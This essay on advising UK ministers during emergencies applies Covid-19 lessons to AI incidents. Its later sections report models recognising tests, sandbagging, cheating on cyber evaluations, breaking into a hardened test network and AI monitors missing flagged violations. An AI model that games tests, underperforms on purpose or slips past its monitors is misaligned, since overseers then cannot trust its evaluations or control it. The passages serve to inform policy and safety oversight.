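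Five scientists wrote short papers and spoke to Johnson that Sunday evening. The UK Government's briefing pack, *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (2020), sets out their question: "Should government intervene now and if so, how?" Professor Sunetra Gupta of Oxford wrote that extraordinary measures were justified only if Covid was deadlier than flu. Even then, she saw protecting vulnerable people while immunity built up among the rest as an alternative to population-wide restrictions. Heneghan, also from Oxford, took a similar line. In *The second wave and the urgent need to tighten social-distance measures*, Edmunds (2020) estimated that about 7% of the population had already been infected, and warned that letting the epidemic run through the other 93% would kill around half a million people. McLean expected infections to exceed the government's worst-case plans within days. Anders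 Tegnell, Sweden's chief epidemiologist, answered that the government should intervene, and called it a myth that Sweden had done nothing. According to Vallance, none of the five argued against some further action.

This exchange tested opposing views well in several ways. Everyone answered the same question in writing beforehand, and the dissenters spoke for themselves in front of people who could reply. Johnson also learned that Sweden's example supported inaction much less than he might have thought.

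But the scientists were asked for a political decision, and their answers mixed facts with values. In her paper, Gupta argued that society accepts a certain number of deaths from flu without changing its way of life, which is a value judgement that a minister may share or reject. She also suggested that immunity was already helping to hold infections down, a factual claim that is hard to reconcile with Edmunds's 7%. It would have been better to ask all five how many people were already immune, and how many infections there would be in four weeks if nothing changed. By 15 October SAGE was estimating 43,000 to 74,000 new infections a day in England, so ministers would soon have learned whose numbers to trust.

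Leaders naturally look for people to challenge advice they dislike, as Johnson did in September. He needed that challenge more in early March, when he and his advisers agreed.

There is little evidence that the meeting changed much. Vallance had the impression that Johnson found the contrary views impractical. That evening officials received an email requesting a paper on fairly mild measures, including a 10pm curfew, with a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", kept in reserve. The next day a circuit breaker headed the list of measures in the *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020). Johnson introduced the curfew on 24 September and a second national lockdown on 5 November. He rejected the dissenters' approach but did not adopt the large package that Edmunds wanted, whereas Van-Tam would have predicted that, given several opinions, he would pick one person's. Vallance thought that economic worries, the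 Treasury and backbench MPs had influenced Johnson, which makes it difficult to blame the delay on the dissenting scientists.

### How far AI experts disagree

A group advising on an AI incident would start further apart than SAGE did, because the epidemiologists who disagreed about Covid-19 still shared a theory of how epidemics grow. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Some of the disagreement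 therefore comes from people not knowing each other's arguments, and an hour's discussion might reduce it.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In a larger survey from late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

These surveys concern the long-term future, and experts who disagree about extinction may well agree about why an AI agent deleted a database. But even when most experts agree on a narrower question, they can still be wrong. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology. Most thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. Testing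 showed that a model had already done so by April 2025, so a minister who relied on the majority view would have been wrong by several years.

The trouble arises partly because companies hold much of the evidence. Wainwright said that even on SAGE, people had different data early in an emergency. In an AI incident, one expert may have read the company's logs, another may have tested an earlier version of the system, and the rest may be relying on a press statement. Before asking for estimates, the chair should find out who has seen what and share whatever can be shared. If the logs must stay confidential, the advice should separately report the estimates of those who have read them. The chair should also check who has seen what when everyone agrees, because ten experts relying on one company's summary provide little more evidence than the summary itself.

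### Reporting a split

Sometimes a group will still be divided after sharing its evidence, arguing and estimating again. Suppose seven experts estimate the probability that the agent in the earlier example has the fault. Four say 2% and three say 12%. If ministers must suspend the agent now or never, they should suspend it if the probability is above 5%. The median estimate is 2%, which favours leaving the agent running, but the mean is about 6%, which favours suspending it. If the secretariat reports only one of these figures, it has in effect made the decision for ministers.

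A minister who trusts all seven equally and wants the lowest expected cost should use the mean, because expected cost rises in proportion to the probability. The median would ignore how worried the minority is. But the minister may have good reason to trust some of the experts more than others, and can do that only if the advice shows both groups and explains why they differ. It could read:

"We agree that the agent took actions nobody authorised, and that it could reach other systems within a day. We disagree about the cause. Four of us think a customer set it up wrongly, and put the chance of a fault in the agent itself at about 2%. Three of us think the same behaviour appears in the logs of customers who set it up correctly, and put the chance at about 12%. The company can settle this in six hours by rerunning two of those cases. Suspending the agent now would be expected to save more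 than it costs if the chance is 12%, but less than it costs if the chance is 2%."

The note should give the experts' reasons but not their names, so that the minister judges the evidence rather than reputations. If the four had said 8% instead of 2%, both groups' estimates would be above the threshold, and the note could record the disagreement in one line. Either way, the chief adviser who presents the note should describe both positions in terms their holders would accept, and should check the wording with one person from each side beforehand.

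## Telling ministers how uncertain the evidence is

Suppose AISI tells ministers there is a 10% chance that an AI agent is faulty. The figure might come from engineers who have run the agent a thousand times, or from one expert who has read the company's press statement. If a minister has only one chance to suspend the agent and wants to minimise the expected loss, the source hardly matters, because 10% falls on the same side of the decision threshold. But the engineers will probably still say 10% tomorrow, while the expert might say 1% or 40%. If ministers can wait, waiting is therefore worth much more when the estimate comes from the expert.

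A minister needs to know how likely the event is, how good the evidence is, and what would change the estimate. Advisers most often leave out the last. An adviser could say, "We would raise this to 40% if the same behaviour appeared in a second customer's logs, which we expect by nine o'clock." The minister would then know what to look for and when to think again. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) treats what would change an estimate as a separate part of confidence, since two estimates can rest on equally good evidence when only one is likely to change soon.

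In ordinary English, it is easy to confuse how likely something is with how good the evidence is. "We have low confidence that the agent is faulty" could mean that the agent is probably fine, or that nobody has any good evidence.

### Words for probabilities

In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to Peter Wyden's history *Bay of Pigs* (1979), the reviewing officers thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but the report to President Kennedy gave it "a fair chance". General David Gray, who led the review, later said he had meant that the chance was not very good. Kennedy seems to have taken the phrase as encouragement. In April about 1,400 exiles landed, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. If the report had included the 30% figure, Kennedy could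 have asked why he should approve a plan that would probably fail. He might still have gone ahead, because he had political reasons to do so and the planners moved the landing to a different beach after the review.

Even people who write a sentence together can mean different things by it. Phillips, in *There's a high probability we'll end up uncertain*, describes two intelligence analysts who agreed to write that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week". They later discovered that one had meant a 30% chance and the other 80%.

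British intelligence analysts now use a fixed scale, the Probability Yardstick, which matches seven terms to seven ranges of probability. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out this scale and a separate system for rating confidence. According to the UK Government, the yardstick also helps analysts avoid words like "might", which seem to express a judgement but don't. The IPCC has a similar scale for climate research.

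| UK yardstick | Probability (approximate) | IPCC scale | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
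| Remote chance | 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The two scales define common words differently. A 60% chance is "likely" to a British intelligence analyst but only "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The British ranges have gaps between them, while the IPCC's overlap, so anything the IPCC calls "very likely" is also "likely" on its scale. An AI emergency would bring together people from GCHQ, universities and companies, and they may not notice that they are using different scales.

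The IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood. It judges whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement among experts is low, medium or high, then combines the two judgements into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. These levels have no percentages because they describe the quality of the evidence, not the chance of the event. The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tells British analysts to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions, and to understand what would follow if an assumption proved wrong. An adviser who has done this already knows most of what would change the estimate.

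The British yardstick works least well for small probabilities, which may be the ones that matter in an AI emergency. A 15% chance of a fault is three times the threshold in the earlier example of the faulty agent, but the yardstick's term for it is "highly unlikely", which would reassure almost anyone. "Remote chance" covers both 4% and one in a million, and 8% falls in a gap between terms. The yardstick was designed for intelligence reports, whose readers usually want to know whether something will happen. When a 6% risk can justify drastic action, advisers should give the number.

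Official writing on AI already uses these terms. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC says AI is "unlikely" to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If the NCSC is using the yardstick's definitions, it sees a 25–35% chance that those goals will fundamentally change, which is much higher than many readers will have assumed.

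### What numbers do to readers

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report that used terms such as "very likely", and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. The answers varied widely and were too close to 50%, so that "very likely" sounded less likely than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" sounded more likely. These problems remained even when volunteers saw the IPCC's table of definitions. Putting the numbers into the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought the answers closer together and closer to the official meaning. A larger study by Budescu and colleagues in 2014 found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages.

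*Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (Wintle and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with the terms American intelligence agencies use. The study divided 924 people into four groups. One group saw only the words, one could click to open a table of definitions, one could see the numbers by moving the mouse over the words, and one saw the numbers in brackets in the text. With words alone, 32% of answers matched the official range, compared with 66% when the numbers were in the text. The table and the mouse-over helped little, presumably because people did not use them. A minister reading a brief late at night is unlikely to turn to an annex of definitions either. Even with the numbers in the text, about a third of answers did not match the official range, so it is worth asking ministers to explain what they have understood.

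Advisers sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure on its own, such as one for unemployment. Others read it with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that it might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly when the uncertainty was in words, and hardly at all when it was given as a range.

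The evidence does not quite fit COBR, because the participants were members of the public, reading facts about the present and under no pressure to act. A minister who must decide within the hour may well be less patient with a range than they were. But the result makes it hard to justify hiding uncertainty to protect trust, particularly since an adviser who gives a single figure and is wrong will lose trust too.

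In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) asked national security professionals whether they would approve hypothetical military actions, and randomly varied whether the chances appeared in words or in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information first. These results contradict the common objection that numbers make officials overconfident because they look scientific.

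In those experiments the risky choice was to act. In an AI incident, leaving the system running may be riskier, and gathering more information may be dangerous, so it is not obvious whether numbers would make a minister more or less willing to act. The study also found that when officials made the estimates themselves, having to use numbers made them more overconfident, especially the worst forecasters. It would be sensible to give ministers numerical estimates from people who have practised estimating and seen how accurate their estimates were.

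SAGE had a way of rating its confidence, but Hallett found that it only occasionally graded the certainty of statements in its minutes. Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE should, from the beginning, have had "the discipline" of separating high from low confidence. His choice of word suggests that only habit and haste prevented it. Ministers did not encourage it much either. Morris, who chaired the Scottish advisory group, said that stressing uncertainty went against normal advice to government, in which people often prefer a single best prediction, and Young said that decision-makers in Northern Ireland looked for certainty. The simplest remedy is to add a box for confidence beside every conclusion on the form for the minutes, so that the secretary has to ask the group what to put in it.

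### Scenarios mistaken for forecasts

A forecast estimates what will happen, such as how many people will be in hospital next Friday. A scenario estimates what would happen under certain assumptions, such as how many people would be in hospital next month if schools stayed open and nobody changed their behaviour. A scenario can be sound even if it never happens, because its assumptions may not hold.

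Hallett judged that ministers and some commentators failed to grasp the difference between scenarios and predictions during Covid-19. Whitty recalled that the scenarios were neither meant nor presented as predictions, "but they were often interpreted as predictions". The confusion was worse because the models usually held people's behaviour constant unless the government changed the rules, whereas real people stayed at home when they became frightened. Ferguson said that few models were built to predict such changes, because nobody understood them well enough.

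The most damaging case came in the autumn of 2020. Modellers had drafted several reasonable worst-case scenarios, which assumed that the government took no countermeasures. When the government announced a second lockdown in England on 31 October, it used these scenarios as part of its public justification. One curve it showed at the press conference rose to about 4,000 deaths a day in December.

Nothing like that happened, and newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for getting it wrong. Ferguson described a wider story in which modellers were "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers". Much of this was unfair, because England went into lockdown on 5 November and nobody can know how many people would have died without it. The deaths that followed therefore can't show that a scenario in which the government did nothing was wrong. But the critics had a point about that curve, which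 had been drawn up weeks earlier. Its assumptions had already proved wrong when the government showed it to the public, since by the end of October it was well above the actual number of deaths.

A minister can legitimately act because of an unlikely worst case, and can say so: "We don't expect this, but we think there is perhaps a one in ten chance of it, and we are not willing to take that chance." The government instead let people think it expected the worst case. This makes it seem that the minister had no choice, and the modellers take the blame when the disaster does not happen.

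Putting a probability on a worst case can mislead ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains how the government scores national risks, defines likelihood as the percentage chance of the reasonable worst-case scenario. The chance of a milder version may be far higher. A minister who reads that a severe cyber attack on hospitals has a 3% likelihood might easily think that the chance of some hospitals being attacked this winter is also 3%.

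An adviser presenting scenarios can avoid most of this by consistently taking a few routine steps. The adviser should put each curve's main assumption in its title, such as "if the agent keeps running and no customer disconnects it", and say how likely that assumption is, or that nobody knows. A forecast for the next few days should appear on the same page, so that ministers can see what the experts expect. When new data arrive, somebody should check the old curves against them and withdraw any that have proved wrong.

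### Doubling times and relative risk

On 21 September 2020, Vallance gave a televised briefing that shows how easily a scenario turns into a prediction, and also how doubling works. The UK had recorded about 3,100 cases on 15 September. He showed what would follow if cases doubled every seven days. In general, if something doubles every d days, then after t days it has grown by a factor of:

2^(t ÷ d)

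Cases that double every seven days double four times in four weeks, a 16-fold increase. That gives about 6,200 a day after one week, 12,400 after two, 24,800 after three and nearly 50,000 by 13 October. Half of the final figure is added in the last week, so people who watch the early numbers tend to think they have plenty of time.

Vallance said that the figure of 50,000 cases was not a prediction, but critics treated it as a failed forecast when the country recorded about 17,000 on 13 October. Cases had grown by a factor of about 5.5 over the previous 28 days, doubling roughly every 11 days. The government had tightened the rules in the meantime, and recorded cases missed many infections. Even so, over four weeks, a doubling time of seven days gives almost three times as many cases as one of 11 days. An adviser who is unsure of the doubling time should therefore calculate the result for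 both ends of the range and give ministers both answers.

Boris Johnson apparently found the scientific evidence hard to understand. Hallett quotes several private notes that Vallance wrote in the evenings. On 22 July 2020, Vallance wrote that the prime minister "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times" and "just couldn't get it". On 11 June, he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". In May, Johnson could remember the different types of Covid test during a meeting but forgot them afterwards.

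These are one man's impressions, written when he was tired and not meant for publication. Vallance also told the Inquiry that he did not think Johnson's difficulty with such concepts was necessarily unique. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. *Misperception of exponential growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975) showed that people badly underestimate how quickly quantities that grow exponentially rise. The timing is still worrying, because by 22 July Johnson had spent four months taking decisions in which the doubling time was one of the most important facts, and his chief scientist thought he still didn't understand it.

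Hallett recommends a short training module on core scientific and modelling concepts, prepared in advance for ministers and officials to take at the start of an emergency. This would help in a pandemic, which lasts long enough for people to use what they have learned, but much less in an AI incident that might be over in two days. Ministers would need the training before such an incident, and many would miss it because they change jobs often. They also start with very different levels of knowledge. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a study of how to brief senior decision-makers, found that their technical knowledge of AI varied greatly, and its participants repeatedly suggested that decision-makers would need a baseline understanding of what AI can do.

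Advisers can get the point across more reliably by writing so that ministers don't need to understand exponential growth. "Infected hospitals are doubling every six hours" leaves the reader to calculate how many hospitals will be affected. For a minister reading at six in the evening, an adviser could give the figures instead: "Ten hospitals have lost their records. If nothing changes, it will be 20 by midnight, 40 by six in the morning and 160 by this time tomorrow."

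Relative risks also need to be translated into numbers of incidents. Suppose a company reports that a new version of its agent is three times as likely to take an action nobody authorised. The rate could have gone from one task in 100 million to three in 100 million. If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a day, the country should then expect an extra incident about every five days. If the old rate was one in 100,000, the same tripling means 200 extra incidents a day. A minister who is told only that the rate has tripled can't tell how many incidents to expect or how bad each is likely to be, and needs to know both.

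### Why an AI test can understate the danger

With an infectious disease, advisers can observe the harm they are worried about, though late and imperfectly. Much of the evidence on AI comes instead from tests. A test score measures what a system did under one set of conditions, with a given amount of effort from the testers, but a minister may take it as a measure of danger.

Elicitation is testers' term for getting the best performance out of a model. They can give it better tools, more attempts or more computing power to work through a task, and each may reveal an ability it already had. Standard tests limit how much computing power an agent can use. AISI found that raising the limits changes the capability it measures, the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and even how fast the field appears to be advancing. A model may therefore fail a test only because it reached the limit on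 computing power. An attacker with a larger budget might get further, so ministers should always ask how much effort the testers made before they treat a failure as reassuring.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In April 2026 AISI reported on a trial of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that detects a test could behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an exercise where some researchers hid it and others looked for it. Recognising a test can also distort the result in the other direction, because an agent that treats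 everything around it as simulated may attack more freely than it would in a real network.

### Why a test can overstate it

High scores can mislead as well. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that finds the answer in the test environment gets credit without carrying out the attack. Such cheating is a bad sign about the model's honesty, and it makes the score a poor guide to the model's skill.

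A test can also become too easy or too familiar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking ability. The Italian company noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model scored 39% when OpenAI used a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Some of the older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the recent ones may be harder to exploit. Either way, a minister who heard only one of these figures would be misled, thinking either that the model could break into anything or that it usually failed.

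Artificial test conditions can make an attack easier or harder than it would be in reality. A test network may have no security staff to notice an intruder, but it may also lack the forgotten accounts and unpatched machines that make real networks easy to enter. Nobody can say in general which difference matters more, so the testers have to describe the conditions and ministers have to hear about them.

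The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses, and so posed meaningful risks to real systems, but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. An adviser who repeated that last finding in the autumn would have reported it accurately. In December AISI published a test in which the same model broke into a hardened network every time it finished a run. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, but a minister who had heard that the model couldn't attack hardened targets would have been badly surprised.

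### The December test

The network, which AISI calls Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the security design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak path deliberately included for the models to find. A model started without any passwords on a machine connected to the network, and had to obtain the credentials that would give it administrative control of the research systems.

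*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headline gives only GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time, five hours, and leaves out the range. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for a lot longer.

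The conditions matter as much as the score. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them from the technical report:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team and no person or AI responding to the attack.
- An important set of Windows protections was off, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards.
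- A configuration error let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, which gave them a better start than AISI had intended.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the clutter that builds up in an old organisation.

A minister may conclude from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models can break into a carefully built network without human help, by a route its builders did not plant. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. The attack costs a few hundred dollars. The minister may also conclude that the advance has been quick, since a model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. It is harder to dismiss the result as a product of the configuration error because an older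 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, faced the same network and failed.

The models beat Zero Energy in twelve runs out of twelve, which is consistent with a true success rate against this network as low as about 78%. (At that rate, twelve successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty.) The larger problem is that all the runs attacked the same network, so they are a sample of one and don't show how many other companies' networks the models could beat.

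The test also doesn't show that the models would get past people who were watching for them. The median run lasted more than half a day, which gives a good security team time to notice something. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on tasks that involved evading detection. That is a reason to think defenders would make a difference, but it doesn't mean they would have a 48% chance of catching a real attack.

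A minister should also avoid treating the result as an upper limit. Zorz reports that AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human directing the agent could improve performance. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker. Real networks may also be easier to enter than a new one that specialists have just spent five months securing.

Above all, the test does not give the probability of a serious attack, which advisers would need to estimate from a chain of events. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that criminals obtain a model this capable without its safeguards in the next six months, a 50% chance that they then use it on a hospital network, and a 30% chance that such an attack succeeds before anyone stops it. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of a successful attack. The December result helps mainly in estimating the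 last figure, and only partly, because real hospitals have staff and old equipment. The first figure depends on how well companies protect their models, which Zero Energy did not test.

AISI could tell a minister this in four sentences. "We have high confidence that these two models, without safeguards, can break into a small, well-built network that nobody is watching. We have low confidence about networks with an active security team, because this test had none. We think success there is a realistic possibility, meaning a 40% to 50% chance. Running the same test with defenders present would change our view more than anything else, and we could do it within a month." The 40% to 50% and the month are invented, but a minister who read a note like this would know what AISI had found, how far to rely on it and what to ask for next.

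How much the missing evidence matters depends on what the minister is considering. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations. Asking companies to install updates and watch their networks more closely is a small burden compared with the damage a serious attack could do, so the December result is easily strong enough to justify it. Restricting a model that millions of people use would be far more disruptive, and a minister would have good reason to ask for the test with defenders before deciding to do that.

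## Offering options or recommending a course

The NCSC responded to the December test with a recommendation. Hardly anyone would object to that, but many people would if AISI told the prime minister to restrict a popular model, even if its evidence were just as good. Advisers have to decide how far to go beyond the evidence, and in an emergency they may have only a few minutes to decide.

### Four roles for an adviser

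In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles an expert can take. He illustrates them with a visitor to an unfamiliar town who asks where to eat. The "pure scientist" offers facts about nutrition and takes no interest in how the visitor uses them. The "science arbiter" answers the visitor's factual questions, such as how far away a restaurant is. The "issue advocate" argues for one particular restaurant. The "honest broker of policy alternatives" describes the available restaurants so that the visitor can choose according to taste.

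Pielke thinks all four roles can be respectable. He objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which people argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. An adviser would be engaging in stealth advocacy if they described an AI agent as "unacceptably risky" as if a test had measured acceptability.

An expert's right role depends partly on whether people want the same thing. If a tornado is approaching a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so information about its path almost settles what they should do. No amount of information would settle a dispute about abortion, because the two sides have different values. Pielke thinks a pure scientist or science arbiter is enough when people share a goal and the facts are reasonably certain. Otherwise experts have to choose between arguing for one option and laying out several.

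An AI incident could easily begin with a shared goal, as when a tornado approaches, and end in a dispute over values, as in the abortion debate. In the first hour of an attack on hospitals, everyone wants it to stop. By the next afternoon, people may disagree about whether to shut down an agent that thousands of businesses depend on. An adviser who was right to be blunt the night before would then need to be more careful.

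The main criticism of Pielke's scheme is that an honest broker can't be neutral, because somebody has to decide which options to include. Pielke answers that honest brokering usually takes a group of people with different views. His model is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995. That office could spend a year or more on a report, whereas a dozen experts on a late-night call to COBR would have little chance to notice options they had all left out.

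Another criticism is that people's goals change when they learn the consequences of pursuing them. Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch make this argument in *Cartography of pathways* (2015), a paper on climate assessments. If they are right, ministers can't just state their aims and leave the experts to list the means. A minister who has said that keeping payments running is essential may think again on hearing that it would put another 40 hospitals at risk. Advisers should therefore expect to go back to ministers at least once, even in a hurry.

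The roles are also hard to tell apart in practice. In their report of 16 March 2020, the Imperial College modellers concluded that suppressing the epidemic was "the only viable strategy". "Viable" depends on the judgement that a country should not let its hospitals be overwhelmed, even though the conclusion reads like an arbiter's answer to a factual question. Few people noticed the judgement because almost everyone shared it.

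### Whether a menu of options is policy-making

Hallett proposed that advisers give ministers a menu of options, and argued that this is not policy-making. She is right in the sense that ministers can reject every option and must answer for whatever they choose. Her proposal would also have helped in early 2020, when modellers were slow to study a lockdown because they assumed politicians would refuse one.

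But that episode also shows the weakness of her claim. Whoever writes the list of options decides what ministers will compare, and leaving an option out can settle the decision as firmly as a recommendation. Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser and secretary of state, joked in his memoirs that officials like to offer three options, only one of which could actually be chosen: nuclear war, present policy and surrender. Writing the list is better described as a part of policy-making that ministers can safely delegate if they can see how the advisers did it.

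Advisers should always include doing nothing and the most drastic measure that is physically possible among the options, because those are the two they are most tempted to leave out. They should also list any other option they considered and dropped, with a brief reason. An option dropped for a political reason ("The public would never accept it") rather than a technical one ("We can't do this before Thursday") should go back among the options.

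A list of options can also mislead by presenting parts of a plan as alternatives. On 21 September 2020 SAGE listed five measures for the government to consider introducing immediately: a short lockdown, advice to work from home, a ban on visiting other households, the closure of pubs, restaurants and gyms, and online teaching at universities. SAGE had also said the country would need a package of measures. The next day Johnson asked people to work from home if they could. He added a 10pm curfew, which was not on the list, and left the other four measures for later.

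People still disagree about whether SAGE recommended a short lockdown or only mentioned it. "Should consider" allows both readings, so ministers could say they had considered all five measures, and critics could say ministers had rejected the scientists' advice. If SAGE had offered two or three complete packages, each with an estimate of its effect on infections, Johnson could have done too little only by choosing a package that was too weak. Instead, he could pick one item from a list and appear to have taken some of the advice.

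### The case for recommending outright

Comparing options takes time. On 16 March 2020 Johnson acted within hours of SAGE's call for more social distancing, and a table of alternatives is unlikely to have produced a faster decision. If the number of hospitals infected in an AI incident doubled every six hours, it would grow by about 40% while a minister spent three hours on a well-designed list of options.

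Ministers may also miss what a technical fact implies. Told only that "the agent has administrator rights on the backup servers", a minister may not realise that the agent could delete the backups, and that the hospitals might then never recover their records. The advice is accurate but of little use unless the adviser also explains these consequences.

Experts can also mislead a minister by describing a danger without proposing a response, because the minister may reasonably assume that they see no need to act immediately. Most ministers will ask advisers what they would do anyway, and an adviser who refuses to answer will seem evasive or unworried.

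### The case against

The best argument against recommending a course is that it gives a judgement about values the authority of science. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely the agent is to be faulty, but has no special knowledge of how to weigh a cancelled operation against a week's lost wages. When the head of AISI says "suspend it", listeners will probably assume the advice is expert on both questions.

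A recommendation also makes it harder for the minister to take responsibility. Ministers look reckless if they refuse it, and if they accept it they can say afterwards that the experts decided. Advisers who have publicly recommended something also have a stake in being proved right, which may affect how they interpret new evidence.

AISI also depends on AI companies for access to their models. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge the institute to have been highly effective but warn that this access has been under threat. If AISI recommended restricting a company's model, the company might share less with it next time. That is a practical reason for AISI to stick to evidence and options, but it also means that when AISI makes no recommendation, it may be trying to avoid annoying a company.

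The calculation for suspending a faulty agent suggests when a recommendation is legitimate. Suspension cost £200 million and averted 80% of a harm estimated at £5 billion. If ministers must act now or never and the probability of a fault is 20%, suspending is better for anyone who values the harm at more than £1.25 billion:

200 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2) = 1,250

A minister would disagree with suspension only if they valued the harm at less than a quarter of the estimate, so AISI could recommend it without making much of a political decision. At a probability of 4%, the harm would have to be valued at £6.25 billion or more to justify suspension. That is above the estimate, so the choice depends on how ministers weigh the harm, and AISI should leave it to them.

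In cases like that, advisers can make the recommendation conditional. They can recommend suspending the agent now if the minister would accept a large loss to protect people who never chose to use it, and leaving it running if the minister wants the lowest expected loss. The minister gets clear advice and sees which value it depends on. An adviser who is still asked for a personal view can give it in the same form.

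### A report that recommends nothing

The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, makes no policy recommendations. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and AISI provides its secretariat. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.

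This restraint helps governments that disagree about regulation use the same account of the evidence. Bengio's team does interpret the evidence, however. They note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. They leave governments to choose between these risks.

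In Pielke's terms, this is mostly the work of a science arbiter and partly that of an honest broker. It suits a report that officials have months to read. A minister during an incident already knows about the evidence dilemma and needs to hear how much damage another day of waiting would do.

### AISI's letter of 29 November 2026

On Sunday 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell, AISI's two directors, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham about companies using AI to build AI. The letter is a good example of how AISI addresses a prime minister, although it did not concern an incident in progress. It contains findings, judgements and possibly recommendations, and readers need to treat each differently.

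There are many specific findings, some of them from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In September, OpenAI valued its research agents' work at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), from a German blog, adds that each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year.

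In AISI's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise this. When the model had to check another model's work, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. This matters because companies increasingly rely on one AI system to monitor another. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents running at once on an internal platform, according to ai-monitor, and people looked at only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records that an automatic monitor had flagged.

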